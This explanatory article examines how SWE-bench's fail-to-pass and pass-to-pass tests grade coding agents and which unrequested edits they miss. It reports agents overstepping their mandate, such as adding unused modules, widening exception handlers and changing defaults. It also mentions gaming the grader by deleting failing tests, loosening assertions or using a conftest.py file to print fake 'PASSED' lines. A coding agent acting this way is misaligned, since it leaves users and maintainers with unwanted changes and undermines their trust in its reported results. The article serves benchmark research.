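# What fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests can detect about unrequested code edits

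## How coding benchmarks grade a patch, and what counts as an unrequested edit

A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks whose answers are graded automatically. Researchers and AI companies use benchmarks to compare coding agents, which are AI systems that read code, edit it and run commands, mostly without human intervention. The best-known benchmark for changes to existing software is SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 popular open-source Python projects. They reported that the model Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks.

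Scores have risen a lot since then. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, evaluated 18 models on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks screened by professional developers. The models solved between 64.0% and 89.4% of the tasks. In all these figures, "solved" means that a fixed list of tests passed, so an agent can solve a task and still make changes nobody asked for.

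### Repositories, patches and tests

A repository contains a software project's files and the history of changes to them. Each saved state in that history is a commit. A patch, or diff, is a text file that lists the lines to remove and add in each file. On GitHub, which hosts these projects, a user opens an issue to report a bug or request a feature. To resolve the issue, a developer submits a patch as a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it into the main code if they accept it.

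Projects also keep tests. A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one small part of the program and compares the result with the right one. The line that makes the comparison is an assertion. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) has a compact example. A user of sympy, an algebra library, found that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the developer's pull request added this assertion:

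`assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`

If the two sides of the comparison differ, Python raises an error and the test fails. A crash before the comparison also makes the test fail. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024), a related benchmark for writing tests, counts any error during execution as a failure.

A regression test checks behavior that already works, so it fails if a later change breaks that behavior. The `kernS` test became a regression test as soon as the maintainers merged the fix.

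Researchers use line coverage and mutants to judge how thorough a set of tests is. Line coverage is the share of a given set of lines that the tests execute. A mutant is a copy of the program with a small deliberate fault, made to see whether any test fails.

### From a merged pull request to a task

Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 pull requests. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files. From each one they took four things:

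- the text of the issue, which is the agent's assignment
- the starting commit, meaning the repository as it stood before the developer's change
- the test patch, made up of the changes to files whose paths contain words such as "test"
- the reference patch, which is everything else the developer changed

The agent receives the issue text and the repository at the starting commit. It never sees the tests.

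To find out which tests are relevant to the fix, Jimenez and colleagues applied the test patch to the old code and ran the tests, then applied the reference patch and ran them again. Each test therefore has a result from before the developer's fix and one from after, with four possible combinations.

| Before the reference patch | After the reference patch | Name | Use in grading |
|---|---|---|---|
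| fail | pass | fail-to-pass | must pass; shows that the agent made the requested change |
| pass | pass | pass-to-pass | must pass; shows that some existing behavior survived |
| fail | fail | fail-to-fail | none |
| pass | fail | pass-to-fail | none |

SWE-bench's *Harness API*, which documents the grading program, has a constant for each of the four outcomes, but only the two lists in the upper rows decide the result. The `kernS` test is fail-to-pass. SWE-bench excludes candidate tasks that have no fail-to-pass test or whose code would not install or run, which leaves 2,294 tasks. These average 9.1 fail-to-pass tests each, and a median of 51 further tests per task check that earlier functionality still works.

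Test results alone determine both types, so a pass-to-pass test is any test in the run that passes both times, whether or not it has anything to do with the code an agent later edits. The run includes only the test files that the developer's pull request changed, so the pass-to-pass list can contain only tests from those files.

### The grading rule

Write *C* for the repository at the starting commit with the test patch applied, *d* for the developer's reference patch and *a* for the agent's patch. *C* ∘ *a* is then the code after the agent's patch, and exec(*t*, *R*) is the result of running test *t* on code *R*. The two lists are

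$$F = \{\,t : \text{exec}(t, C) = \text{fail},\ \text{exec}(t, C \circ d) = \text{pass}\,\}$$

$$P = \{\,t : \text{exec}(t, C) = \text{pass},\ \text{exec}(t, C \circ d) = \text{pass}\,\}$$

and the grade is

$$\text{resolved}(a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{exec}(t, C \circ a) = \text{pass for every } t \in F \cup P \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Grading gives no partial credit, so one failure among a hundred tests leaves the task unresolved. A listed test that is missing from the log counts as a failure. A patch also fails if it still can't be applied to the code after one automatic attempt to repair its formatting. Goel and colleagues report that grading resets the test files, so an agent's edits to them don't affect the result.

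The agent's patch enters the grading formula only as part of the code that the tests run on. The formula doesn't include the patch's length, the files it touches, or the wording of the issue. Benchmarks use the developer's patch earlier, to sort the tests into fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass lists. Two patches with the same test results therefore get the same grade, even if their code looks very different.

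Patches that pass the same tests can differ greatly in size. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted an off-by-one error in a short Python function and confirmed that a one-line correction passes all five of the task's tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input validation, type conversion, handling of missing values and resampling of a curve, and its version passed the same five tests. Their tasks are single functions, but test-based grading can miss extra edits in whole repositories too. Researchers in automated program repair call a patch that passes its tests "plausible" rather than correct, a term Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) adopt in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*

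### What makes an edit unrequested

An unrequested edit is a change in the agent's patch that the task did not ask for and that the requested change does not need. For example, if a fix has to change a function's arguments, the agent must also update the code that calls the function. Those updates are not unrequested edits, even though the issue never mentions the callers.

Goel and colleagues illustrate their method with an invented example that also helps illustrate the definition. An issue reports that `parse_date("")` raises an error when it should return `None`. The developer's fix adds two lines. An agent submits a patch with four separate blocks: the fix, a check on the input's type, a renamed local variable, and a line that writes a debugging message to the log. Undoing the fix makes the task's test fail, but the test still passes after undoing any one of the others. Those three blocks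 are all unrequested, but renaming a local variable leaves the function's behavior unchanged, while a type check can change what happens on unusual inputs.

Goel and colleagues warn against defining an edit as unrequested just because the tests pass without it. A block that the tests do not need may still serve what the developer intended, so they treat the share of such blocks as an upper bound on the real excess. For example, if an issue asks for two things and the tests check only one, the code for the other was requested, but removing it would not make any test fail.

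Whether an edit was requested has to be judged against the text the agent received, because the developer's patch is also an unreliable standard. Jimenez and colleagues noticed that many reference patches include structural improvements well beyond the issue. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a sympy task whose original pull request fixed three separate issues in the function `nthroot_mod`, while the task text describes only one. An agent that copied the developer's scope would go well past its assignment, but one that fixed only the described issue would fail the tests, as OpenAI saw models do. OpenAI's engineers audited 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently and found tests for unmentioned functionality in 18.8% of them, which was part of the reason the company stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. The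 rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, wrote detailed instructions for an AI judge that reads coding sessions and scores how far the agent went past the user's mandate. They define the mandate as what a reasonable user would think they had authorized, given the literal request, any stated limits, and any loosening remark such as "clean it up while you're in there". For each doubtful action, the judge considers whether the task strictly required it, whether the user would be surprised or annoyed to find it in the diff, and whether it crossed a limit the user had stated. The first criterion carries over directly to the definition of an unrequested edit. The other two are more useful for judging how serious the edit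 is.

### Cases that are easy to confuse with it

Unrequested edits are probably most often confused with clumsy fixes, which attempt the requested change but break something else. Jimenez and colleagues describe a task from Sphinx, a documentation generator that formatted one kind of parameter section incorrectly when a certain setting was on. Their model, SWE-Llama, edited the right function, but its new code behaved as if the setting were always on. A test that checked the output with the setting off exposed the mistake. The edit was a faulty attempt at the requested change and included nothing outside the request.

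Another agent could break the same behavior by tidying a neighboring function that nobody had mentioned, and the harness would record the same failed test. A failed pass-to-pass test is good evidence of damage, but a person has to read the diff to determine whether the damage came from overreach or from bad work on the assigned problem. The quality of an edit also doesn't affect whether it was requested. Lim and Neo instruct their judge to give a correct, well-tested refactor the same score as a botched one if the user authorized neither.

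A patch that makes the requested change in a different but valid way can also look like overreach, especially when compared line by line with the developer's. Jimenez and colleagues intended to allow such solutions. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 patches judged correct, of which 45 differed from the developer's, some by changing code in a different place. A patch's size is a better sign of overreach than its difference from the developer's, but it is still sometimes misleading. When Zhu and colleagues audited 100 passing repairs that were far larger than the known minimal fix, they found unnecessary edits in 82.3% of the cases that reviewers could decide and legitimate alternatives in the rest.

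These alternatives sometimes fail the tests. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code for errors, the tests import a helper function named `get_annotation`, which the developer wrote but the issue never mentions. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error, even though it broke nothing and did only what was asked. Jimenez and colleagues tried to exclude such tasks by discarding those whose tests raised import errors on the old code, but this one evidently got through.

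Supporting work is the most awkward of these cases because a strict reading of the definition would count it as unrequested. Nobody asked for a new test, and the fix runs without one. But in most well-run projects, a requested change is expected to come with a test that checks it, and in every SWE-bench pull request the developers edited tests along with the code. Counting such tests as overreach would also obscure the other extra edits. Goel and colleagues found that 81.5% of agents' passing patches on SWE-bench Verified edit a test file, and that test edits make up 61% of the extra edits they counted. They report test edits separately from code edits and note that a reviewer may welcome many of them. The allowance covers only tests that support the fix. An agent that deletes a failing test it was not asked to touch, or loosens an assertion until it passes, has made a rather bad unrequested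 edit, and Lim and Neo include both among their examples of overeager behavior.

### Behavior under chosen tests, and the scope of the whole diff

The grading rule scores only the behavior that the chosen tests exercise. Judging whether a patch stays within scope requires comparing every changed line with the request, including lines that no test runs and lines that don't change behavior. In open-source projects, maintainers make that judgment. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a research note from the evaluation group METR, identifies the lack of maintainer review as one way the benchmark differs from real work.

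Some researchers have begun to score a patch's behavior and scope separately. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026), a small pilot study, counts the expected places the agent edited, the ones it missed, and the extra or protected files it changed. It separately records whether the resulting program does what the task required. A patch can therefore score well on behavior and badly on scope. SWE-bench gives a single score, which an unrequested edit can lower only by making a fail-to-pass or pass-to-pass test fail.

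## How the two test lists are chosen, and which tests are never run

An unrequested edit can make an agent fail a SWE-bench task only by breaking a listed test, so it matters how the listed tests are chosen. Jimenez and colleagues sorted the tests by their results before and after the reference patch. To get these results, they used a program that installed each project with the software versions its release needed, ran the project's test command without the patch and then with it, and saved a log of each run.

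The two lists can contain only tests that the test command runs. If the developer's pull request changed only `tests/test_dates.py`, the command is in effect `pytest tests/test_dates.py` (pytest is a common program for running Python tests). It runs every test in that file, including those the developer didn't change, and no tests from other files. Grading is limited in the same way. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* describes the grading step as running "the repository's test suite", which is easy to misread as every test in the repository.

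To compare the logs, the program has to find the test names in them. Projects print their results in different formats, so SWE-bench has a separate parser for most projects. According to *UTBoost* (2025), which examines how SWE-bench grades agents, these parsers are handwritten and average 23 lines of code. A test whose name the parser misses can't be on either list.

About a fifth of the 11,407 candidate tasks passed all the checks. The published dataset includes both lists of test names, so the harness doesn't have to rerun the reference patch each time it grades an agent.

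### Unstable tests

Some tests are flaky: they pass or fail at random on the same code. Jimenez and colleagues ran the tests once before the reference patch and once after, which can put a flaky test on the wrong list. A test that fails one run in ten for reasons unrelated to the task has an 81% chance of passing both times and becoming a pass-to-pass test, after which it will fail one correct patch in ten. It also has a 9% chance of failing first and passing second, which would make it a fail-to-pass test even though the patch did not cause the change.

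Later benchmarks repeat the test runs. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro*, a benchmark of 1,865 longer tasks from 41 repositories. They ran the tests several times on the reference solution and dropped any problem whose tests did not pass every time. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a large collection of tasks in many programming languages, keeps only tasks whose test results stayed the same over three runs. Three runs catch some unreliable tests, but a test that fails one run in ten has only a 27% chance of failing at least once in three runs, compared with 88% in 20 runs.

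### What the harness does with test files the agent changed

Goel and colleagues found that most passing patches on SWE-bench Verified edit at least one test file, so the harness needs a rule for these edits. The original procedure applied the developer's test patch first, then the agent's patch. The current harness applies the agent's patch first, then runs a stored script for the task. Grading resets the test files, so an agent can't pass by weakening the assertions used to grade it.

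The test command doesn't run test files that the developer's pull request didn't touch, so the agent can change those files without affecting its score. If the pull request didn't touch `tests/test_export.py`, for example, the agent could delete a test from it and get the same score.

New test files have no effect either, because the command doesn't name them. *Do SWE-Agents Solve Multi-File Issues Like Humans?* (2025) lists the files in one patch that the agent OpenHands wrote for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The patch changed one source file and added `reproduce_error.py` and `test_edge_cases.py`. A maintainer would probably ask for the first to be removed, and perhaps both, but neither file affects the SWE-bench result.

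Support files are an exception. Pytest automatically loads any `conftest.py` that applies to the tests it is running, so an agent's version of that file can affect the graded tests. According to a comment in the harness code, a patch could use such a file to print its own "PASSED" lines into the log. The harness therefore also records the test command's exit status, a number that indicates success or failure. It rejects the run if the status indicates failure but the log contains no failed test.

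The harness looks up each listed test in the log. How it treats the test depends on the test's result and which list it is in. The rule is more lenient for six JavaScript projects that SWE-bench added later.

| Result in the log | Fail-to-pass test | Pass-to-pass test | Either type, in the six JavaScript projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| passed | success | success | success |
| failed | failure | failure | failure |
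| stopped with an error | failure | failure | success |
| skipped | failure | success | success |
| missing | failure | failure | success |

The row for skipped tests shows a small gap in what the harness can detect. Python projects often skip a test when an optional library isn't installed. If an unrequested edit broke the code that detects the library, all the tests that need it would skip, and the harness would count the pass-to-pass tests among them as successes. SWE-bench closed this gap for fail-to-pass tests, because otherwise a patch could resolve a task by making all of them skip.

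### How much of the test suite is missing

In *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 11,769 tests per task in the full test suites for SWE-bench Verified. In the full SWE-bench, the two lists together average about 121 tests per task, or roughly 1% of the tests the developers wrote. The two averages come from different sets of tasks, but the gap is far too large for that to matter much.

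Chen and colleagues also recorded which tests execute the functions that contained the bug, and found an average of 528 per task on SWE-bench Verified. So even for those functions, most of the relevant tests are probably on neither list.

Listed tests can run code far from the fix, because programs share helper functions. A test of date parsing may run code from a dozen files. If an unrequested edit breaks a widely used helper, some listed test will often fail, and an edit that stops a central module from loading may make them all fail. The edits most likely to go undetected are those to a separate feature with its own test file. Suppose an agent asked to fix `parse_date` also changes how the project exports reports. The tests in `tests/test_export.py` might fail if they were run, but the harness never runs them, and it records the task as resolved.

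The number of pass-to-pass tests is a poor guide to this risk. Tasks from the plotting library Matplotlib average 242 such tests and tasks from the web framework Flask average 33, but 242 tests from one or two files may all exercise the same small part of the program.

### Running every developer test

Wang and colleagues measured what the tests that SWE-bench doesn't run would have caught. They took the accepted patches that three agents from 2024 had submitted for SWE-bench Verified. For each task, they applied the developer's test patch and ran every test file in the repository twice, once with the agent's patch and once with the reference patch. They counted a patch as incorrect if at least one test passed with the reference patch and failed with the agent's. To rule out flaky tests, they took each test that had exposed a difference and ran it 20 more times with the reference patch.

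| Agent | Accepted patches | Failed another developer test | Resolve rate before | Resolve rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 53.0% | 49.2% |

The resolve rate fell by 4.5 percentage points on average, and the ranking of the three agents stayed the same.

One of the failures was CodeStory's patch for the task django-13279. Django is a web framework that encodes the session data it stores, such as whether a visitor has logged in. The task was to make Django use its older encoding when a particular setting is `sha1`. CodeStory's patch passed every test in the files that the developer had changed, but it failed another developer test, which exercises `_legacy_decode`, the existing function that reads the older format. Wang and colleagues concluded that the agent's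 encoder was probably incompatible with the existing decoder.

The encoder was the change requested in the issue, so this was a faulty attempt at it rather than an unrequested edit. Wang and colleagues did not separate the 68 failing patches into these two kinds. Their overall rate of 7.8% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of accepted patches containing an unrequested edit that a functional test elsewhere in the project would have caught. The rate may differ for newer agents.

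The ceiling also leaves out tests for coding conventions, which some projects have, such as a check for spaces at the ends of lines. Wang and colleagues excluded patches that failed only those tests. That makes sense for a study of whether patches work, but a study of unrequested edits would have reason to count them, because they are among the few tests that can fail on an edit that changes only formatting.

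### How other benchmarks choose regression tests

Unlike SWE-bench, *SWE-rebench V2* runs the project's full test suite before and after the reference patch, partly to detect unintended side effects. A pass-to-pass test can therefore come from anywhere in the project.

The benchmarks Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench also run the entire suite, according to *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026), which used the Java tasks from both. But running every test doesn't guarantee a good fail-to-pass list. In some of those tasks the tests passed both with and without the fix, and in others the tests the developer added or changed did not go from failing to passing. Removing these tasks and some duplicates left 250 of the 293.

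SWE-Bench Pro relies more on human judgment. Deng and colleagues compared pairs of consecutive commits and took the new and modified tests from the later one. Reviewers then dropped tests that were irrelevant to the task description or too broad. This filter clearly improves the fail-to-pass list, because it keeps an agent from failing over something nobody asked for. It would do harm if applied to pass-to-pass tests, because tests unrelated to the task are the ones that might catch unrelated edits. Deng and colleagues describe the review once as covering the fail-to-pass list and once as covering all tests. They also don't specify which files the pass-to-pass tests come from, so it is hard to tell how well their benchmark guards against edits elsewhere in the code.

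*SWE-fficiency* (2025) is a benchmark in which agents try to make existing code run faster. Its tasks come from pull requests that changed no tests, so SWE-bench's rule would have selected nothing. It instead uses existing tests that execute at least one line the developer changed, because a test that never runs the modified code can't reveal a regression in it. This reasoning holds for the developer's changes, but an agent may change other lines, and the benchmark excludes tests that cover those lines unless they also run a line the developer changed.

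### The cost of a full run, and smaller selections

Chen and colleagues found that running the full test suite took an average of 23 minutes and 49 seconds per task, and 37 minutes and 31 seconds for scikit-learn. SWE-bench reports that grading all 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the benchmark, takes 15 to 50 minutes on one machine. At Chen and colleagues' average, running full suites for those 300 tasks would take about 119 hours, or about 10 hours with 12 tasks running at once. That is practical for a published score, but would be a much bigger burden for a team that grades thousands of attempts while training a model.

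A longer list also gives flaky tests more chances to fail a correct patch. If each of *n* tests fails at random with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false failure is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If each test fails at random once per 100,000 runs, the chance of at least one random failure is about 0.1% for 121 tests and 11% for 11,769. Anyone who grades with the full suite therefore needs to rerun failed tests, as Wang and colleagues did.

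Chen and colleagues tried to get most of the benefit from a few tests with their tool, TestPrune. It gives a language model the issue text and prompts it to identify which functions are probably at fault. The model also picks ten test files that seem relevant. TestPrune runs the tests in those files that pass on the old code, records which lines of the suspected functions each test executes, and repeatedly selects the tests that execute the most lines not yet covered. When more than three tests tie, the model chooses among them.

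The selected set averages nine tests and takes 52 seconds to run. These tests execute 71% of the buggy-function lines that the full suite reaches, and the median is 98%, so coverage is high on most tasks and low on some. About 63% of the selected tests run a buggy function.

Agents can use this selection while they work. In one Django task, an agent's first patch broke the test `test_load_empty_dir`. The agent read the failure message, revised the patch and solved the task. Giving two agents access to the selected tests increased the number of issues they resolved by 8.0% to 9.4%.

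For unrequested edits, though, TestPrune has much the same weakness as SWE-bench's own lists. It selects tests for the code that the issue points to, and its 71% figure applies only to that code. If the issue is about dates and the agent also changes the export feature, TestPrune will probably leave out the export tests. A grader could do better by selecting tests based on the lines the agent changed, which are known by the time grading starts.

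Even the full suite contains only the checks that developers thought to write. Wang and colleagues used newly generated tests to compare the agents' patches with the reference patches. On average, the developers' own tests had failed to detect 82.7% of the patches that behaved differently.

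## What must happen before a test fails on an unrequested edit

When OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, it explained that if the pass-to-pass tests pass, the edit "has not inadvertently broken unrelated sections of the codebase". That promises too much, and not only because most of a project's tests never run. A test can run an edited line and still pass. For a test to fail because of an unrequested edit, five conditions have to hold:

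1. Selection: the test is on the fail-to-pass or pass-to-pass list.
2. Execution: the test runs the edited code.
3. State change: on the test's input, the edit gives some variable a different value or sends the program down a different path.
4. Propagation: the difference reaches an output, such as a returned value or a written file.
5. Assertion: an assertion checks that output and rejects the new value.

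Each condition depends on the ones before it. Only a crash can skip any of them, because it fails the test without any assertion.

### An example patch

An invented patch shows how the chain works. A small Python package fetches search results from a library catalogue over the web. The server sends the results in pages of 20, and the function `fetch_all` collects them. A user reports that `fetch_all` drops the last page unless it is full, so a search with 45 results returns only 40. The agent fixes this and makes three unrequested changes.

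| Change | File | Executable lines | Requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the last page even if it is not full | `pages.py` | 10 | yes |
| Catch every kind of exception when reading a record, instead of one kind | `records.py` | 12 | no |
| Add a module that saves results to disk, which nothing imports | `cache.py` | 17 | no |
| Cut the default timeout from 30 seconds to 5 | `settings.py` | 1 | no |

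Thirty of the 40 lines are unrequested. The developer's pull request changed one test file, `tests/test_pages.py`, so all the task tests come from that file. They use a fake server that returns prepared records immediately and needs no network.

The fail-to-pass test puts 45 records on the fake server, calls `fetch_all` and checks that 45 results come back. The pass-to-pass tests cover a search with exactly 40 results, a search with none, and `fetch_page`, which fetches a single page. The agent's patch passes all of these tests, so the harness records the task as resolved.

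### Where the conditions come from

Software testing researchers worked out most of the steps between an edit and a failing test decades ago, while studying how faults stay hidden. *A dynamic failure model for performing propagation and infection analysis* (Voas, 1990) built on three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a program to fail: the program must reach the fault, the fault must make the program's internal state incorrect, and the incorrect state must eventually cause incorrect output.

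Voas wanted to find the places in a program where tests can easily miss a fault, and gave an example for each condition. A fault in a rarely executed line seldom affects anything. If the correct statement is `x := x mod 10000000` and `x` is almost always a positive number below 100, many wrong constants would leave the same value in `x`. If a program outputs `x*y` and `y` is almost always zero, a wrong value of `x` rarely changes the output.

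*PIE* (Voas, 1992) estimates how often each condition holds by running the program many times. The technique is named after its three estimates: propagation, infection (the field's word for the change in state) and execution. To estimate infection, Voas altered the code at one location and checked whether the program's data changed. To estimate propagation, Voas altered the data directly and checked whether the output changed.

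For a randomly chosen input, write *E* for the event that the edited code runs, *S* for a change in state and *O* for a change in output. Since *O* can't happen without *S*, or *S* without *E*, the chance that the edit shows in the output is

$$P(O) = P(E)\,P(S \mid E)\,P(O \mid S).$$

Suppose half of all inputs run an edited line, the edit changes the program's state for a fifth of those, and the changed state alters the output for a tenth of those. One random input then has a 1% chance of exposing the edit. A set of 51 random inputs, matching the median number of regression tests in a SWE-bench task, has about a 40% chance. Real tests aren't random, and tests from a single file tend to use similar inputs, so the chance is probably lower for an edit outside that file's subject.

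Voas's conditions end at the output, which is enough if a person examines everything the program produces. An automated test compares only the values its assertions check, so an extended model adds "revealability", which requires an assertion to check a value that the edit has changed. The model is usually called *reachability, infection, propagation and revealability*, where "reachability" means execution. *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) credits the extension to Li and Offutt, who also concluded that failure to propagate is the main reason tests miss a mutant.

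Paul Ammann and Jeff Offutt's teaching material made the four-part model standard in testing courses. In *Model-driven Test Design*, Johnson-Matthews (2024) describes revealability as the tester's duty to observe part of the incorrect portion of the program's state. These models omit selection because they concern tests that somebody runs, so a model for benchmarks has to add it.

The models also assume that the code is wrong, but an unrequested edit may be correct. A five-second timeout might even be an improvement. Larry Morell's earlier "creation condition", which Voas extended, fits unrequested edits better because it holds when substituting alternate code changes the computation, whether or not the result is correct.

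The right comparison is therefore between the agent's version of the program and the same version with one edit *u* undone. Take the tests that pass with *u* undone. For each such test *t*, let *E*, *S* and *O* now record whether *t* runs the edited code, whether the state differs and whether an output differs, and let *A* record whether an assertion rejects the difference. Then

$$\text{caught}(u) \iff \text{some } t \in F \cup P \text{ has } E_t(u) \wedge S_t(u) \wedge O_t(u) \wedge A_t(u),$$

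where *F* and *P* are the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass lists, and a crash satisfies *A* on its own. A single test with an unbroken chain is enough to catch the edit. For the edit to escape, the chain has to break for every listed test, though it can break at a different condition in each.

### The new module

Nothing in the package imports `cache.py`, so no listed test executes any of its 17 lines, and none can fail because of them. Running the project's full test suite wouldn't help, because the other tests were also written before the module existed. The agent may have added its own test for the module, but the harness doesn't run new test files.

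Some projects have a test that imports every module to check that it loads. Such a test would run the top-level lines of `cache.py`, including the lines that define its functions, but not the code inside those functions. It would fail only if the import failed, for example because the new module imports a package that isn't installed.

In this case the passing tests correctly indicate that the program's behavior hasn't changed for anyone. But the maintainers have to review 17 lines they didn't want and either delete them or keep them working. If someone later imports the module, they will rely on code that the project never tested.

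### The wider exception handling

Before the agent's change, the core of the helper in `records.py` looked like this:

```python
try:
    return Record(int(raw["id"]), raw["title"])
except KeyError:
    return None
```

If a record has no title, Python raises a `KeyError`, the helper returns `None`, and `fetch_all` skips the record. If the record's number is malformed, say `"n/a"`, Python raises a `ValueError`. The old helper doesn't catch that, so the search stops with an error message. The agent rewrote the helper to catch `Exception`, which covers nearly every error. If one of 45 records has a malformed number, the search now returns the other 44 without a warning.

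This kind of edit is realistic. Goel and colleagues describe how unneeded code in agents' patches changes behavior, and their example is code that raises or swallows an exception on nearby inputs.

All 45 records on the fake server are well formed. The tests execute the part of the helper that reads a record, but that part produces the same records as before, so the edit doesn't change the program's state there. The lines that would make a difference are in the exception handler, which no listed test executes.

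Now suppose the project already has this test in `tests/test_records.py`:

```python
with pytest.raises(ValueError):
    read_record({"id": "n/a", "title": "Atlas"})
```

The test passes only if the call raises a `ValueError`. On the agent's patch, the call enters the new handler and returns `None`, so the test would fail. The benchmark misses the edit only because it doesn't select this test, as the developer's pull request didn't touch `tests/test_records.py`. A benchmark that ran the full suite would catch the edit. If the project had no such test, someone would have to write one.

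The wider handler can also hide other mistakes. Suppose another of the agent's edits makes the helper crash on titles longer than 200 characters. With the old handler, any test that used a long title would fail, whatever its assertions were. The new handler skips the record instead, so only a test that checks which records came back, or how many, would fail. Voas pointed out that adding a fault to a program can lower its failure rate, and an overly broad exception handler can easily do this.

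### The shorter timeout

The timeout edit gets much further along the chain. Python runs the line `TIMEOUT = 5` whenever a test imports the package, so every listed test executes it. The edit also changes the program's state every time, because `TIMEOUT` now holds 5 instead of 30. `fetch_page` then passes that value to the server object.

In production, that object would time out on any reply that takes more than five seconds. The fake server replies immediately and ignores the timeout value, so the change doesn't affect any output in the tests. A user with a slow connection, whose searches used to finish in eight seconds, will now get errors. The listed tests cannot detect this, although a coverage report would count the line as tested.

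Two small changes to the tests would make one fail on the agent's patch. The fake server would have to record its arguments, which would include the new timeout, and a test would have to assert that the recorded timeout is 30. Developers often avoid writing that kind of test because it also fails whenever they change the default on purpose.

The harness reports the same result for the timeout, the exception handler and the new module, even though only the first two change what users will experience. Passing tests don't distinguish an edit that has no effect from one whose effect they didn't detect.

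### Configuration, dependencies, documentation and logging

Agents also edit files that aren't program code, and add code that doesn't change the program's results. For most of these edits, we can predict which of the steps needed for a test to fail won't happen.

| Edit | Where the chain usually breaks | What could still make a test fail |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, such as a README or changelog | execution: no test runs the text | the project runs the examples in its documentation as tests |
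| Comments and formatting | state change: the program computes the same values | a test checks the source code's style |
| Configuration, such as deployment settings | execution: the tests never load the file, or they use settings of their own | the file also configures the test program |
| Dependency version | execution: the tests run with packages installed earlier, so the new version never loads | the harness reinstalls the project after applying the patch |
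| Logging | assertion: the message reaches the log, but no test reads the log | a test compares printed output, or the logging call itself crashes |
| Slower code with the same results | assertion: no test measures the time | the test run exceeds its time limit |

The exceptions matter most for configuration. A Python project's `pyproject.toml` can hold settings for the package, its formatting tools and pytest in one file. An agent changing the line length there could also change a pytest setting, for example by making pytest treat warnings as errors. Tests that used to pass with a warning would then fail, even though the program is the same.

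On SWE-bench Verified, Goel and colleagues classified 21% of the extra edits in passing patches as program code, 13% as documentation, and 5% as comments or formatting. Nearly all the rest were edits to tests. They had a separate category for configuration files, but the other shares add up to 100%, so configuration edits must be rare in that sample. They are probably more common in web applications and other deployed services, which depend more on configuration than the Python libraries in SWE-bench.

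Goel and colleagues identified comment and formatting edits in Python by comparing the syntax trees of the code before and after each edit. A syntax tree represents a program's structure without its comments or spacing. If the trees match once documentation strings are removed, the edit can't have changed the program's logic. Renaming a local variable changes the tree, so it counts as a code edit even though the program's results stay the same.

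For edits to documentation, comments and formatting, passing tests correctly indicate that behavior hasn't changed, but they don't show whether the maintainers want the edit. Dependency edits are riskier. Suppose the agent raises the minimum version of the project's web request package from 2.0 to 3.0. The tests run with the already installed 2.0 and pass. The next person to install the project gets 3.0, which none of the tests have run with.

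An extra log message may only be clutter, but one that includes a password or a customer's address is a security problem. The usual tests pass either way. Goel and colleagues found that leftover debugging messages almost never remain in agents' passing patches, but that finding doesn't cover log messages that an agent adds on purpose as part of its solution.

### A one-line edit that a pass-to-pass test catches

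The default page size is in `settings.py`, next to the timeout. Suppose the agent had also raised it from 20 to 50, perhaps to reduce the number of requests. That would be another unrequested one-line change to a default. But one of the pass-to-pass tests puts 45 records on the fake server and makes this check:

`assert len(fetch_page("maps", 1)) == 20`

Importing the package runs the edited line and sets the page size to 50. `fetch_page` requests 50 records from the fake server and gets all 45. The assertion compares 45 with 20 and fails, so the harness records the task as unresolved, even though the requested fix works.

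The fail-to-pass test still passes on the same edit. `fetch_all` collects every page, so it returns 45 results whether they arrive in three pages or one. The page size changes the program's state, but the difference disappears before `fetch_all` returns.

The catch therefore depends on one assertion about the size of one page. If the developers had checked only that the page wasn't empty, the edit would have escaped. It would also have escaped if the test had calculated its expected value from the package's own settings:

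`assert len(fetch_page("maps", 1)) == min(PAGE_SIZE, 45)`

Here the edit changes both sides of the comparison, and they still agree. Program repair researchers have encountered an extreme version of this problem. Wu and colleagues describe an audit of an early benchmark that included repairs to the PHP interpreter. The benchmark's setup allowed the patched interpreter to be used in checking its own test results.

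### Why a failed test does not prove overreach

The chain describes how an unrequested edit can make a test fail, but tests can also fail for other reasons. Suppose the harness reports that the pass-to-pass test for a search with exactly 40 results has failed, and the agent's patch contains three unrequested edits. The failure alone doesn't show that any of those edits caused it.

The fault may instead be in the 10 requested lines, as it was in SWE-Llama's patch for Sphinx. For example, the agent's new loop might always fetch one page after the last full one. That works for 45 results, but with 40 there is no third page. If the server responds by sending the second page again, `fetch_all` returns 60 results. The test would still fail if all three extra edits were undone.

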